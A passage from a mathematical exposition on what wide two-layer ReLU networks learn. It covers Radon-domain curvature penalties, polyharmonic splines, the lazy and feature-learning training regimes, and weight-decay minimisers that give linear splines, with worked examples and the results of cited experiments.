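The Laplacian of the network is thus the back-projection of the unit strengths. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, inverted this relation:

$$\beta = -\gamma_d\,\mathcal{R}\big\{(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2} f\big\}, \qquad \gamma_d = \frac{1}{2(2\pi)^{d-1}} .$$

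The operator acts like $d+1$ derivatives. Two of them come from the Laplacian, and the other $d-1$ remove the blur. The proof uses the *Fourier slice theorem*: for a fixed direction $\theta$, the frequencies of $\mathcal{R}f$ as a function of $c$ are the frequencies of $f$ along $\theta$. With one input, a hyperplane is a single point, and the Radon transform is the value of $f$ at that point. The formula then gives $\beta = f''/2$ for each orientation, so right-facing and left-facing units each contribute half of $f''$.

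The inversion assumes that $\beta$ is even, meaning that two units with the same fold but opposite directions have equal strengths. If their strengths are opposite instead, their contributions to the Laplacian cancel and the units add up to a linear function $u\cdot x + v$. Curvature does not determine this function, just as it does not determine the straight line with one input.

The rest of the argument follows the one-input case. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the cheapest way to produce the strengths $\beta$ costs

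$$\int \frac{\beta(\theta,c)^2}{\zeta(\theta,c)}\,d\theta\,dc, \qquad \zeta(\theta,c) = p(\theta,c)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|w\|^2 \mid \theta, c\big].$$

Ongie and colleagues used the inversion for a different cost, the integral of $|\beta|$, which arises when the weights of both layers count.

### The theorem for several inputs

Jin and Montúfar put these steps together in their Theorem 6. It makes the following assumptions about the initial weights:

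- The input-weight vector is never exactly zero.
- The pairs $(w, b)$ and $(-w, -b)$ have the same distribution.
- The length of $w$ and the bias $b$ are sub-Gaussian, so very large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.
- The directions and offsets have a joint density.

For any finite data set and a large enough width, there are a vector $u$ and a number $v$ such that gradient descent with small steps fits the adjusted labels $y_j - u\cdot x_j - v$ exactly. On any bounded region, the trained network is, with high probability, within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the function that solves

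$$\min_g \int \frac{\Big(\mathcal{R}\big\{(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}(g - f_0)\big\}(\theta, c)\Big)^2}{\zeta(\theta, c)}\,d\theta\,dc$$

among functions that fit the adjusted labels. (The published statement puts the original labels in this constraint, but the proof uses the adjusted ones.) Two technical conditions limit the candidates. The numerator must vanish where $\zeta$ is zero, and $(-\Delta)^{(d+1)/2}(g - f_0)$ must meet an integrability condition that makes the inversion valid.

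The one-input theorem has no such symmetry assumption. The proof for several inputs requires it because the Radon transform determines only even strengths, and these have the smallest norm only if opposite orientations are equally common.

The proof also includes the claim that the solution is unique once there are at least $d+1$ data points, but the points must not all lie on one hyperplane. For example, the three points $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ lie on a line in the plane, and adding any multiple of the second input to a solution changes neither the fit nor the penalty.

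### A closed form

The penalty is constant if the initial directions are uniform on the unit sphere, every input-weight vector has length 1, and the biases are uniform on an interval $[-a, a]$ that reaches at least as far as the most distant data point. The Radon transform then drops out of the problem. He and Tian (2026), in *Sharp Sobolev Sandwich and Approximation Rates of Radon-Domain $L^p$ Ridge Integral Spaces*, give a short proof of the identity behind this. Taking $(d-1)/2$ derivatives of $\mathcal{R}f$ in $c$ gives a function whose squared integral is a constant times that of $f$. Using up $(d-1)/2$ of the $d+1$ derivatives in this way leaves $(d+3)/2$, and the penalty becomes a multiple of

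$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^d} \Big((-\Delta)^{(d+3)/4}(g - f_0)(x)\Big)^2 dx .$$

For one input this is the integral of squared curvature. For any number of inputs, Jin and Montúfar's Theorem 8 gives the solution as

$$g(x) - f_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^m \lambda_j\,\|x - x_j\|^3 + u\cdot x + v, \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j = 0, \quad \sum_j \lambda_j x_j = 0 .$$

Such a function is a *polyharmonic spline*. The data give $m$ equations and the side conditions give $d+1$, as many in total as there are unknowns.

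In the one-input example with labels 0, 1 and 0 at $-1$, 0 and 1, the coefficients are $-\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac14$, with $u = 0$ and $v = \tfrac32$. Both side conditions hold, and for $x$ between 0 and 1 the formula gives

$$\tfrac12 x^3 - \tfrac14\big((1+x)^3 + (1-x)^3\big) + \tfrac32 = 1 - 1.5x^2 + 0.5x^3,$$

the natural cubic spline found earlier.

The cube appears in every dimension because of the kernel. Bach (2023), in *On the relationship between multivariate splines and infinitely-wide neural networks*, calculated the random-feature kernel for this initialisation. For inputs no farther than $a$ from the origin, it is

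$$K(x, x') = \frac{a^2}{6} + \frac{x\cdot x'}{2d} + \frac{\kappa_d}{24a}\,\|x - x'\|^3 ,$$

where $\kappa_1 = 1$ and $\kappa_2 = 4/(3\pi) \approx 0.42$. Units that share a direction $\theta$ respond only to $\theta\cdot x$, so they contribute the one-input kernel, which contains $|\theta\cdot(x - x')|^3$. Averaging this over all directions gives a multiple of $\|x - x'\|^3$, since no direction is special.

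In an ordinary network, where the linear function is not free, the learned function is a weighted sum of the curves $K(x_j, x)$, so it still consists of cubed distances and a linear function. Its coefficients no longer have to satisfy the side conditions, but they determine the linear function. For one input, Bach writes the kernel norm with the same curvature, slope and offset terms as Liang and Montúfar, but with half their coefficient on the offset. His kernel supports their value. For $a = 2$ and the labels 0, 1 and 0, the smallest possible squared norm under the kernel is 27.43, but his formula gives a lower value, 27.375, for the cubic spline that fits the same data.

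*Neural Splines* (2020) uses the infinite-width kernel with three inputs to reconstruct a surface from scanned points. The method finds the minimum-norm function that equals zero at each point and has a prescribed gradient there, perpendicular to the surface.

### The example in the plane

Place the three data points in the plane, at $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, and keep the labels 0, 1 and 0. The coefficients stay the same, and setting the undetermined slope in the second input to zero gives

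$$g(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^3 - \tfrac14\|x - e\|^3 - \tfrac14\|x + e\|^3 + \tfrac32, \qquad e = (1, 0).$$

Along the first axis, the function is the cubic spline. The function also varies with the second input, even though the labels contain no information about it. It forms a hill rather than a long ridge, falling from 1 at the origin to 0.586 at $(0,1)$ and $-0.090$ at $(0,2)$.

The hill follows from the unit strengths. For constant $\zeta$, the strength of the folds with direction $\theta$ and offset $c$ is proportional to $\sum_j \lambda_j|c - \theta\cdot x_j|$. This is the piecewise linear formula from the one-input case, applied to the data points projected onto $\theta$. At an angle $t$ to the first axis, the projected points are $-\cos t$, 0 and $\cos t$, and the strengths form a tent between the outer two. The three projections coincide and the strengths vanish only at 90 degrees. The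 network therefore has folds at nearly every angle, and the oblique ones bend the function in the second input too.

The function also keeps bending outside the data, unlike the one-input spline, because each fold is an infinite line that passes within distance 1 of the origin. Far from the origin, the graph looks like a cone with unequal sides, falling with slope 1.5 along the first axis and 0.75 along the second.

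### The effect of more inputs

With a constant penalty, a function on a bounded region has a finite cost only if it has about $(d+3)/2$ square-integrable derivatives. Bach proves that this condition is also sufficient, as do He and Tian, who take the biases to reach slightly beyond the region. The functions with finite cost therefore form a *Sobolev space* of that order. When $d$ is odd, the order is a whole number and the penalty consists of ordinary squared derivatives. With three inputs, for example, it sums the squares of all third derivatives.

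Gaussian initial weights also make the penalty vary with a fold's distance $c$ from the origin. Jin and Montúfar's formula implies that the penalty is proportional to $(1 + c^2/r^2)^{(d+3)/2}$, where $r$ is again the spread of the biases divided by the spread of the weights.

| Inputs $d$ | Derivatives required, constant penalty | Gaussian penalty at $c = 2$ relative to $c = 0$, for $r = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
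| 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 3 | 3 | 125 |
| 10 | 6.5 | about 35,000 |

The last column grows because a Gaussian vector with many components is long. A fold's distance from the origin is the size of the bias divided by this length, so most folds are close to the origin.

Uniform biases have a different drawback. They put most folds where there is little data. With 100 independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1, data points lie about 10 from the origin, so the biases must span at least $-10$ to 10. But along any one direction, about 95% of the data lie between $-2$ and 2, and about four fifths of the units have folds outside that interval.

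Halving a bump's width while keeping its height multiplies the constant-$\zeta$ penalty by 8 regardless of the number of inputs, so the growing number of derivatives does not penalize narrow spikes more heavily relative to broad bumps. For each extra input, halving the width reduces the bump's volume by another factor of 2, and the extra half derivative exactly offsets this. If the penalty used only second derivatives, then with more than four inputs it would go to zero as a spike of fixed height narrowed.

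The requirement is strict, however, for a function that varies in only one direction. Suppose the cubic spline from the running example depends only on the first of several inputs. Its third derivative jumps at the data points, so it has just under 3.5 square-integrable derivatives. Its penalty on a bounded region is finite with up to three inputs but infinite with four or more, although the function is no more complicated. A network can still fit any finite sample of it, but the required weight change grows without limit as the sample fills the region.

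The network also cannot lower the penalty by concentrating its folds in the one direction that matters. If it confines the same total strength to half the range of angles around that direction, the squared penalty rises by a factor of about $2^{d-1}$, which is 2 for two inputs and 512 for ten. A single fold has an infinite penalty. The initial weights fix how many units point in each direction, and training only the output weights cannot change this. To learn that a function depends on only a few directions, the network has to change its input weights.

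### Experiments with two inputs

Jin and Montúfar trained two-input networks with directions uniform on the circle and biases uniform on $[-2,2]$. The initial function was again zero, so they could compare each network directly with the polyharmonic spline. They show networks with 10, 160 and 2,560 units. The largest gap between network and spline shrank roughly like $n^{-1/2}$. At that rate, the gap with 2,560 units should be one-sixteenth of the gap with 10. A larger data set gave similar results.

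They repeated the comparison with Gaussian weights of variance 1 and biases of variance 1 or 0.1. Because the Radon problem is hard to solve numerically, they calculated the best weight changes on a grid of possible units instead. This checks that finite networks approach the infinite-width fit, but only the runs with uniform biases test the translation into a penalty on functions. In the run with a bias variance of 0.1, a slight difference remained even at large widths. They attribute it to the linear adjustment, the same cause as in the one-input experiment with a steep trend.

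### A sum of one-input curves

Heiss and colleagues, in the second part of their study, describe the same networks without the Radon transform. Their starting point is the *additive model* from statistics, which predicts an output by adding a smooth curve for each input. They replace the separate inputs with all possible directions and write

$$f(x) = \int \varphi_\theta(\theta\cdot x)\,d\theta ,$$

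where $\varphi_\theta$ is a one-input curve for the direction $\theta$. They call the result an infinite generalised additive model. Up to a constant factor, the cost of a function is

$$\min_{\varphi} \int\!\!\int \frac{\varphi_\theta''(c)^2}{\zeta(\theta, c)}\,dc\,d\theta ,$$

where the minimum runs over all the ways to split $f$ into such curves. Each curve must be zero on the side where its units are off.

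The weight $\zeta$ is the same as in Jin and Montúfar's theorem, and $\varphi_\theta''(c)$ is the unit strength $\beta(\theta, c)$, so the two descriptions measure the same weight changes. The additive form is easier to picture, since it applies the one-input penalty in every direction. But a function can be split in many ways, so the additive form still requires a minimisation over the splits. For example, in the plane, $\|x\|^2$ is the sum of a parabola in each input, and it is also an equal mixture of parabolas in all directions. The first split has an infinite penalty because it uses only two directions. The Radon transform gives the split with the smallest penalty directly, provided that the initial weights are symmetric and the linear function is free.

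Heiss and colleagues need neither condition. Their requirement that each curve vanish on one side accounts for the linear function, so they don't adjust the labels. Their main theorem extends their one-input result on ridge regression to any number of inputs, replacing the adapted spline with the additive model. It still assumes bounded offsets, which excludes the Gaussian weights that Jin and Montúfar allow. It also gives no rate of convergence.

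They illustrate the theory with 64 noisy samples of $\|x\|^2$ and a network of 4,096 units. Near the data, the trained network's slopes were close to the true value, $2x$. Far away, the graph became a cone with a slope of about 1 in every direction, although the true function keeps getting steeper. One would expect a cone when most folds pass near the data and continue in straight lines beyond it. The experiment doesn't test the additive formula, because they did not calculate the function it predicts for this data.

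## When all the weights are trained

Ordinary gradient descent changes the input weights and biases along with the output weights, so the breakpoints can move. If they move too little to matter, the curvature penalty still describes the learned function. How far they move depends on the width and on the relative weight sizes and step sizes of the two layers.

### Why the first layer can stay almost still

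When unit $k$ is on at the input $x$, the network's output has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = w_k x + b_k, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_k} = a_k x, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k} = a_k .$$

When the unit is off, all three derivatives are zero. In the setting of Jin and Montúfar, the input weights and biases start at order 1 and the output weights at order $n^{-1/2}$. The derivative with respect to the output weight is therefore of order 1, and the other two are of order $n^{-1/2}$. With equal step sizes, an input weight moves only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as far as an output weight. Fitting the data changes each output weight by order $1/n$, so each input weight changes by order $n^{-3/2}$. With 10,000 units, and ignoring constants that depend on the data, an output weight of about 0.01 changes by about 0.0001, and an input weight of about 1 changes by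 about 0.000001.

A change in an input weight is also multiplied by the small $a_k$ before it reaches the output. Its effect on the function is of order $n^{-2}$, and $n$ such effects add up to order $1/n$.

Jin and Montúfar's Theorem 10 proves this estimate for the *linearised network*, which replaces $f$ by its first-order approximation in all the weights around their starting values. The theorem compares training all of this network's weights with training only its output weights, using the same step size. At any input and every training step, the two functions differ by order $1/n$. The vector of first-layer weights moves a distance of order $1/n$, and the output weights in the two runs differ by order $n^{-3/2}$. The theorem assumes squared error and a step size below the usual stability limit. It also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for all the weights, divided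 by $n$, stays above a fixed positive number at every width.

The actual network is not linear in its weights, so Jin and Montúfar also have to bound the difference between it and its linearisation. They use a 2019 theorem by Jaehoon Lee and colleagues, which shows that this difference is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ for a wide network. In Corollary 11, they combine the two results to show that training all the weights gives the same function as training only the output weights, up to order $n^{-1/2}$. The weaker rate comes entirely from the linearisation error.

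They also trained real networks both ways from the same initial weights, using the five-point data set with uniform initialisation. The gap between the two trained functions shrank roughly like $n^{-3/2}$, faster than either bound, so they suggest that the bound of order $1/n$ could perhaps be improved.

### The scaling in neural-tangent-kernel papers

Many theoretical papers write the network as

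$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{k=1}^n \tilde a_k \max(0,\; w_k x + b_k),$$

with $\tilde a_k$ of order 1. This is the *NTK parametrisation*, named after the neural tangent kernel, the kernel that describes training all the weights of a linearised network. Since $a_k = \tilde a_k/\sqrt{n}$, the initial function is the same as before, but gradient descent on $\tilde a_k$ behaves differently. A step of size $\eta$ on $\tilde a_k$ has the same effect as a step of size $\eta/n$ on $a_k$, while the input weights still take steps of size $\eta$. Compared with equal steps in the standard form, the first layer learns $n$ times as fast relative to the output layer.

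Each input weight now moves by order $n^{-1/2}$. This goes to zero as the network widens, but the combined effect of $n$ such moves on the function does not, so Jin and Montúfar's reduction to the output weights fails. They write that this parametrisation leads to the adaptive regime, but Williams and colleagues treat it as a second kind of kernel training, which fits the usual definitions better. By those definitions, a network in the *kernel regime* behaves like its linearisation and its features stay fixed, while in the *feature-learning regime* its breakpoints move substantially.

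The kernel in the NTK parametrisation has two parts:

$$K_{\text{NTK}}(x,x') = K(x,x') + \sigma^2\,(xx'+1)\,\Pr[\text{a random unit is on at both } x \text{ and } x'] .$$

Here $K$ is the random-feature kernel for the output weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the mean square of $\tilde a_k$. The second part comes from the first layer. A small change in a bias adds a step function that jumps at the unit's breakpoint, and a small change in an input weight adds $x$ times such a step. Steps are rougher than hinges, so the penalty on them involves the function's first derivative instead of its second.

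Williams and colleagues express the resulting norm in their Corollary 6. The published formula needs three corrections. It inherits the missing factor in $\zeta$, it multiplies the first-layer terms by $\sigma^2$ where it should divide, and its last term has $x^2$ in a denominator where the derivation gives $x^4$. With these changes, the squared norm of $f$ is the minimum of

$$\int \frac{f_1''(x)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int \frac{f_2'(x)^2 + g'(x)^2}{p(x)}\,dx$$

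over all the ways to write $f(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + x\,g(x)$, where $p$ is the density of breakpoints. (Like their theorem for the output weights, it covers functions with particular boundary conditions.) Kinks are affordable under this norm, since the squared first derivative stays finite at a kink.

For example, suppose the data are $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the input weights are $\pm1$, the biases are uniform on $[-2,2]$, $\sigma^2 = 1$, the initial function is zero and $b_0$ is fixed. The probability in the kernel is then $(4 - |x-x'|)/8$, which has a kink at $x = x'$, so the learned function has a kink at every data point. At the middle point its slope drops abruptly by 0.95, about half the tent's drop of 2. At $x = \pm0.5$ the learned function equals 0.622, while training only the output weights gives 0.679 and the tent equals 0.5.

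In the standard parametrisation, the first-layer part of the kernel is $n$ times smaller. With 1,000 units, the value at $x = 0.5$ falls by only about 0.0004 in the same calculation, and this drop is proportional to $1/n$. The $n^{-3/2}$ rate that Jin and Montúfar measured therefore probably does not continue at larger widths.

### A conserved quantity in each unit

At finite width, the balance between a unit's two layers decides how readily its breakpoint moves. To derive this, let $r_j = f(x_j) - y_j$ be the errors, and add them up over the data points at which unit $k$ is on:

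$$Q = \sum_{j\,\text{on}} r_j, \qquad P = \sum_{j\,\text{on}} r_j x_j .$$

With infinitely small steps, gradient descent on half the squared error moves the unit's weights (dropping the index $k$) according to

$$\dot a = -(wP + bQ), \qquad \dot w = -aP, \qquad \dot b = -aQ ,$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. Multiplying the first equation by $a$ gives $a\dot a = -awP - abQ$, which equals $w\dot w + b\dot b$. It follows that

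$$\delta = a^2 - w^2 - b^2$$

never changes. Williams and colleagues state this as their Lemma 3. Steps of finite size $\eta$ change $\delta$ slightly, by an amount of order $\eta^2$ per step.

If $\delta$ is positive, $a^2$ is always at least $\delta$, so the output weight cannot change sign and the unit always bends the function in the same direction. If $\delta$ is negative, $w^2 + b^2$ is always at least $|\delta|$, but the output weight can change sign and reverse the bend.

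The equations also give the speed of the breakpoint $c = -b/w$:

$$\dot c = \frac{a}{w}\,(Q + cP).$$

A unit's breakpoint moves quickly during training when its output weight is large and its input weight is small. Take again the units $3\max(0, 2x-1)$ and $\max(0, 6x-3)$, which compute the same function. Suppose each belongs to a network with error $r$ at the single data point $x = 1$.

| Unit | $\delta$ | Speed of breakpoint | Rate of change of slope change |
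|---|---|---|---|
| $3\max(0, 2x-1)$ | 4 | $2.25r$ | $-11r$ |
| $\max(0, 6x-3)$ | −44 | $0.25r$ | $-19r$ |

The first unit's breakpoint moves nine times as fast, but its slope change adjusts more slowly. Two weight settings that compute the same function can therefore lead to different functions after training.

For the general case, Williams and colleagues treat a unit as an arrow in the direction of $(w, b)$, with length $|a|\sqrt{w^2+b^2}$. The arrow's length responds to the error with strength $a^2 + w^2 + b^2$, but its sideways motion, which moves the breakpoint, responds only with strength $a^2$. When $\delta$ is very negative, $a^2$ is a tiny share of $a^2 + w^2 + b^2$ and the breakpoint hardly moves. When $\delta$ is very positive, the two strengths are almost equal. In Jin and Montúfar's setting, $a^2$ is of order $1/n$ and $w^2 + b^2$ is of order 1, so in a wide network almost every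 unit's breakpoint hardly moves.

The regime depends on both the sign of $\delta$ and the factor in front of the sum. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the *mean-field* scaling, in which each unit contributes so little that its weights must change by order 1 to fit the data, however wide the network is.

| Network output | Initial output weights | Typical move of a breakpoint | Wide-network limit |
|---|---|---|---|
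| plain sum | order $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | kernel regime, curvature penalty |
| sum divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | order 1 | $n^{-1/2}$ | kernel regime, with first-derivative terms |
| sum divided by $n$ | order 1 | does not shrink | feature learning |

The overall size of the initial weights matters too. A network's output at a given data point is a smooth function of its weights until some unit switches on or off. Larger initial weights are usually farther from these switches. Jin and Montúfar estimate that, for a single unit and $m$ data points, the chance of a switch within a fixed distance of the initial weights falls like $m/s$ when those weights are multiplied by a large number $s$. They plotted the output of networks with 1 to 125 units over a slice of weight space. The surface looked close to linear when the initial weights were multiplied by 10, and much less so when they were halved.

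### How breakpoints gather at data points

In the three-point example with an initial function of zero, the only error at the start is at the middle point, where $r = -1$. Any unit that is on there has $Q = -1$ and $P = 0$, so its breakpoint moves at speed $-a/w$. If the output weight is negative, a right-facing unit's breakpoint starts left of zero and moves right, while a left-facing unit's starts right of zero and moves left, so both approach the middle point. These units lower the function at the middle point, where it should rise, and they lower it less as their breakpoints get closer. Once a breakpoint crosses zero, its unit is off at the middle point and the initial error no longer moves it. The breakpoints of upward-bending units move away from the middle point. The downward bends therefore collect near the tent's corner.

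To explain why breakpoints gather, Sahs and colleagues treat the squared error as a function of one breakpoint's position, with everything else fixed. Between neighbouring data points this function is a parabola, and two parabolas meet at each data point. If both have their minimum on the same side of the data point, the breakpoint passes through. If the left parabola has its minimum to the left of the data point and the right parabola has its minimum to the right, the data point repels breakpoints. If these positions are swapped, a breakpoint that crosses the data point from either side turns back, so the data point attracts breakpoints. Williams and colleagues derive a similar condition from the errors. They find that breakpoints collect where the error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the neighbouring errors.

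A data point that attracts breakpoints can begin to repel them as the errors change during training. In the experiments of Sahs and colleagues, clusters of breakpoints stayed at a data point for some time, then suddenly left together or split in two. When the breakpoints left at slightly different times, the cluster spread out.

### Experiments on the balance between layers

Williams and colleagues fitted networks to samples of a sinusoid at different values of $\delta$, training each for 10,000 passes through the data. The fit was smooth at one extreme, where they trained only the output weights, but breakpoints clustered at the sample positions at the other, where they trained only the first layer. Intermediate values of $\delta$ gave intermediate curves. They plotted the results but did not measure the distance to either kind of spline.

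A second experiment fitted networks of increasing width to ten points from a square wave. As width increased, the learned functions approached a cubic spline. The experiment trained only the output weights, so it supports the theory for a fixed first layer but doesn't test whether that layer stays fixed when it is trained too.

Sahs and colleagues made more informative measurements. They multiplied the initial input weights and biases by a number $\alpha$ and divided the output weights by it, which leaves the initial function unchanged. At the start of training, this multiplies the speed of the breakpoints by $1/\alpha^2$ and the speed of the slope changes by roughly $\alpha^2$. They trained networks on random data to almost zero error, with five random seeds for each setting, and compared each result with straight-line interpolation and the natural cubic spline. The table gives the average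 root-mean-square distances.

| $\alpha$ | Uniform start: from straight lines | Uniform start: from cubic spline | He start: from straight lines | He start: from cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.442 | 0.320 | 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.282 | 0.233 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.048 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.050 | 0.212 | 0.083 |

If only the output weights trained, $\alpha$ would not affect the learned function, because multiplying every feature by the same number does not change which fit is closest. The differences down each column must therefore come mainly from the first layer. With the uniform start, networks were close to the cubic spline at $\alpha = 10$ and above, close to straight lines at $\alpha = 3$, and far from both below that. Sahs and colleagues call this last group underfitting linear splines, with breakpoints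 clustered at only some of the data points.

With the He initialisation, no value of $\alpha$ brought the networks close to straight-line interpolation. Sahs and colleagues attribute this to breakpoints concentrated near zero and to an initial function that is not flat. In a separate test on a sine curve with bends far from the origin, they found that breakpoints could not move far from where they started, so training does not necessarily bring them to where they are needed. Spreading the initial breakpoints evenly over the data reduced the average test error on the sine curve from 4.10 to 2.28 but made no clear difference on a parabola.

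### Other optimisers

The argument for ignoring the first layer relies on gradient descent moving each weight in proportion to its derivative. Sign descent instead moves every input and output weight by the same amount, but the output layer still accounts for most of the change in the function, by a rough count. If every weight moves by $\epsilon$, the output weights can change the function by order $n\epsilon$, and the input weights, which act through output weights of order $n^{-1/2}$, by order $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$. The first layer's share is then about $1/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/n$ under gradient descent. For 10,000 units, that is 1% instead of 0.01%.

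Liang and Montúfar prove the reduction for mirror flow (mirror descent with infinitely small steps) when all the weights are trained. Their Theorem 2 covers potentials that apply one smooth function $\phi$ to each weight's change and sum the results, where $\phi$ has a positive second derivative everywhere. In a wide network, no weight moves by more than order $n^{-1/2}$, the kernel stays close to its initial value, and the learned function approaches the one learned under gradient flow. In their experiment with 4,860 ReLU units, the potentials $x^2$, $|x|^3 + x^2$ and $x^4 + x^2$ gave the same curve and nearly the same path through weight space. The theorem does not cover entropy, because entropy is undefined for negative weights.

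The scaled potentials described earlier, which act on $n$ times each weight's change, remove this agreement. The weights now move by at most order $1/n$, so training is still *lazy*, meaning that it fits the data while hardly changing the weights. But the kernel can change substantially, because in mirror flow it includes the inverse second derivative of the potential, and the scaled potential evaluates this at $n$ times the change, which does not shrink. In Liang and Montúfar's measurements on absolute-value networks, the largest weight change went to zero under all three potentials as the width grew, but the kernel stayed near its initial value only for $x^2$.

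Liang and Montúfar also solved the curvature problem numerically for the scaled potential $|x|^q + 0.1x^2$. As $q$ fell towards 1, the solution looked increasingly like straight-line interpolation, although the breakpoints were fixed. Their theorem does not cover powers below 2, so this result describes the penalty and has not been shown to hold for trained networks.

### Which regime a practical network is in

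For a two-layer network with one input, the choice between two common initialisations can decide the regime. The He initialisation gives the input weights a variance of 2 and the output weights a variance of $2/n$. This matches Jin and Montúfar's assumptions, as does PyTorch's default. The Glorot initialisation gives both layers a variance of $2/(n+1)$. If the biases shrink at the same rate, factoring about $1/\sqrt{n}$ out of each layer leaves the sum divided by $n$. This is the mean-field scaling, so the breakpoints keep moving at any width. Sahs and colleagues' calculation for the initial function is consistent with this. The expected sum of squared slope changes is $4n/(n+1)^2$ for Glorot, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while for He it stays at 4.

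A suitable initialisation guarantees the kernel regime only in the limit. At the ordinary He scale, $\alpha = 1$, the networks of Sahs and colleagues ended far from where the same networks ended at $\alpha = 100$, so their first layers still mattered. Jin and Montúfar's networks, trained on other data and with up to 1,280 units in the plotted examples, closely followed the output-weight fit. One can repeat their comparison for a particular network by training it twice from the same weights, once with the first layer frozen, and comparing the two functions.

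Large deep networks are further from the theory. Williams and colleagues wrote in 2019 that these networks do not show the traits of lazy training in practice, because their filter weights move significantly from their initial values. They added that feature learning gave better results on new data in experiments, for reasons that were poorly understood. Liang and Montúfar still list the implicit bias of deep nonlinear networks as an open problem, even for ordinary gradient descent.

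## Minimising the weights of both layers

When the first layer can change, rescaling can make any unit's output weight as small as one likes, so the output weights alone no longer measure a function. One remedy is to count the squared weights of both layers and leave the biases free:

$$C = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^n \left(a_k^2 + w_k^2\right).$$

*Weight decay*, a common addition to training, adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error. Among networks that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest sum often computes a function with sharp corners instead of a smooth curve.

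### From squares to absolute values

Rescaling unit $k$ to the weights $s w_k$, $s b_k$ and $a_k/s$ changes its share of the cost to

$$\frac12\left(\frac{a_k^2}{s^2} + s^2 w_k^2\right) \ge |a_k||w_k| ,$$

with equality when the two rescaled weights have the same size. For example, $3\max(0, 2x-1)$ has a cost of 6.5, and $\max(0, 6x-3)$, which is the same function, has a cost of 18.5. The cheapest version has both weights equal to $\sqrt6$ and a cost of 6. Savarese and colleagues credit this step to Neyshabur and colleagues, who published it in 2014. It turns the cost of a network into

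$$\sum_{k=1}^n |a_k||w_k| ,$$

the sum of the absolute slope changes at the breakpoints.

The penalty on squared weights thus becomes a penalty on the absolute values of the bends, so sharing a bend among several units does not lower it. Suppose the slope must rise by 1. One unit can do this with $a = w = 1$, for a penalty of 1. Ten neighbouring units can each make a bend of 0.1 with $a = w \approx 0.32$, for a penalty of 0.1 each, so the total is again 1. When training changes only the output weights, sharing does lower the penalty, which spreads the bending out. The density of breakpoints also stops mattering, because a free bias can put a breakpoint anywhere without adding to the penalty.

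### The cost of a function

To find the lowest cost of a given function, let $r(x)$ be the curvature that right-facing units contribute at $x$, and $l(x)$ the curvature from left-facing units. Then $f'' = r + l$, and the cost is the integral of $|r| + |l|$. Far to the right only right-facing units are on, so $f'(+\infty) = \int r\,dx$. Far to the left only left-facing units are on, so $f'(-\infty) = -\int l\,dx$. It follows that

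$$\int (r - l)\,dx = f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty).$$

For any real numbers $r$ and $l$, $|r| + |l|$ equals the larger of $|r + l|$ and $|r - l|$. The cost is therefore at least $\int|f''|\,dx$ and at least $|f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|$.

The network can always reach the larger of these bounds. If $\int|f''|\,dx$ is larger, it is enough to divide each bend between right-facing and left-facing units in proportions that give the correct end slopes. If the end slopes give the larger bound, the network also needs pairs of units whose bends cancel and leave a straight line. The result is the formula of Savarese and colleagues, who derived it with a Lagrange multiplier:

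$$R(f) = \max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\; |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the *total absolute curvature*. It equals the total change in slope along the graph, adding the sizes of all increases and decreases, so it stays finite for functions with kinks.

The end slopes matter when the data have a strong trend. The line $y = x$ has no curvature, but its penalty is 2. The function $\max(0, x+1) - 1$ fits the points $(-1,-1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ with a penalty of 1, because it is flat to the left of the data. Adding a direct connection from input to output with unpenalised weights removes the end-slope term, so the line's penalty becomes zero.

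### Why kinks are acceptable

In the example with the points $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the slope of the tent drops from 1 to $-1$, so the integral of its absolute curvature is 2. The slope of the cubic spline drops from 1.5 to $-1.5$, which gives an integral of 3. This reverses the earlier ranking, in which the integral of squared curvature was 6 for the cubic and infinite for the tent.

The tent has a smaller total change in slope than any other fit. Every fit rises by 1 between $-1$ and 0 and falls by 1 between 0 and 1, so its average slope is 1 on the first interval and $-1$ on the second. Its slope must therefore change by at least 2 in total. A smooth curve bends before it reaches the middle point, so it has to start steeper than 1, and the extra steepness adds to the total change.

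The same argument applies to every gap between data points. Savarese and colleagues prove that for any data, the linear spline is among the fits with the smallest weight norm, provided that its slopes outside the data also minimise this norm. They show that a network with about as many units as data points is wide enough to reach the minimum.

### Four points with many answers

The linear spline is not always the only minimiser. For the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(3,3)$, the joining lines have slopes 0, 1 and 2. The linear spline has kinks at 1 and 2, each with a slope change of 1, so its penalty is 2. The function $2\max(0, x - 1.5)$ also passes through all four points, and its single kink has a slope change of 2, so it has the same penalty. A smooth fit that is flat up to 1, follows $(x-1)^2$ from 1 to 2, and continues in a straight line also has a penalty of 2. In all three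 cases the slope rises from 0 to 2 without falling, and the penalty doesn't depend on how that increase is spread out. At $x = 1.5$, however, the three functions equal 0.5, 0 and 0.25.

Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described all the minimisers among piecewise linear functions, assuming that the straight line is free. At each interior data point, the joining lines either turn up, turn down or continue straight. These directions determine the shape of every minimiser:

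- It agrees with the linear spline up to the second data point and from the second-to-last one onwards.
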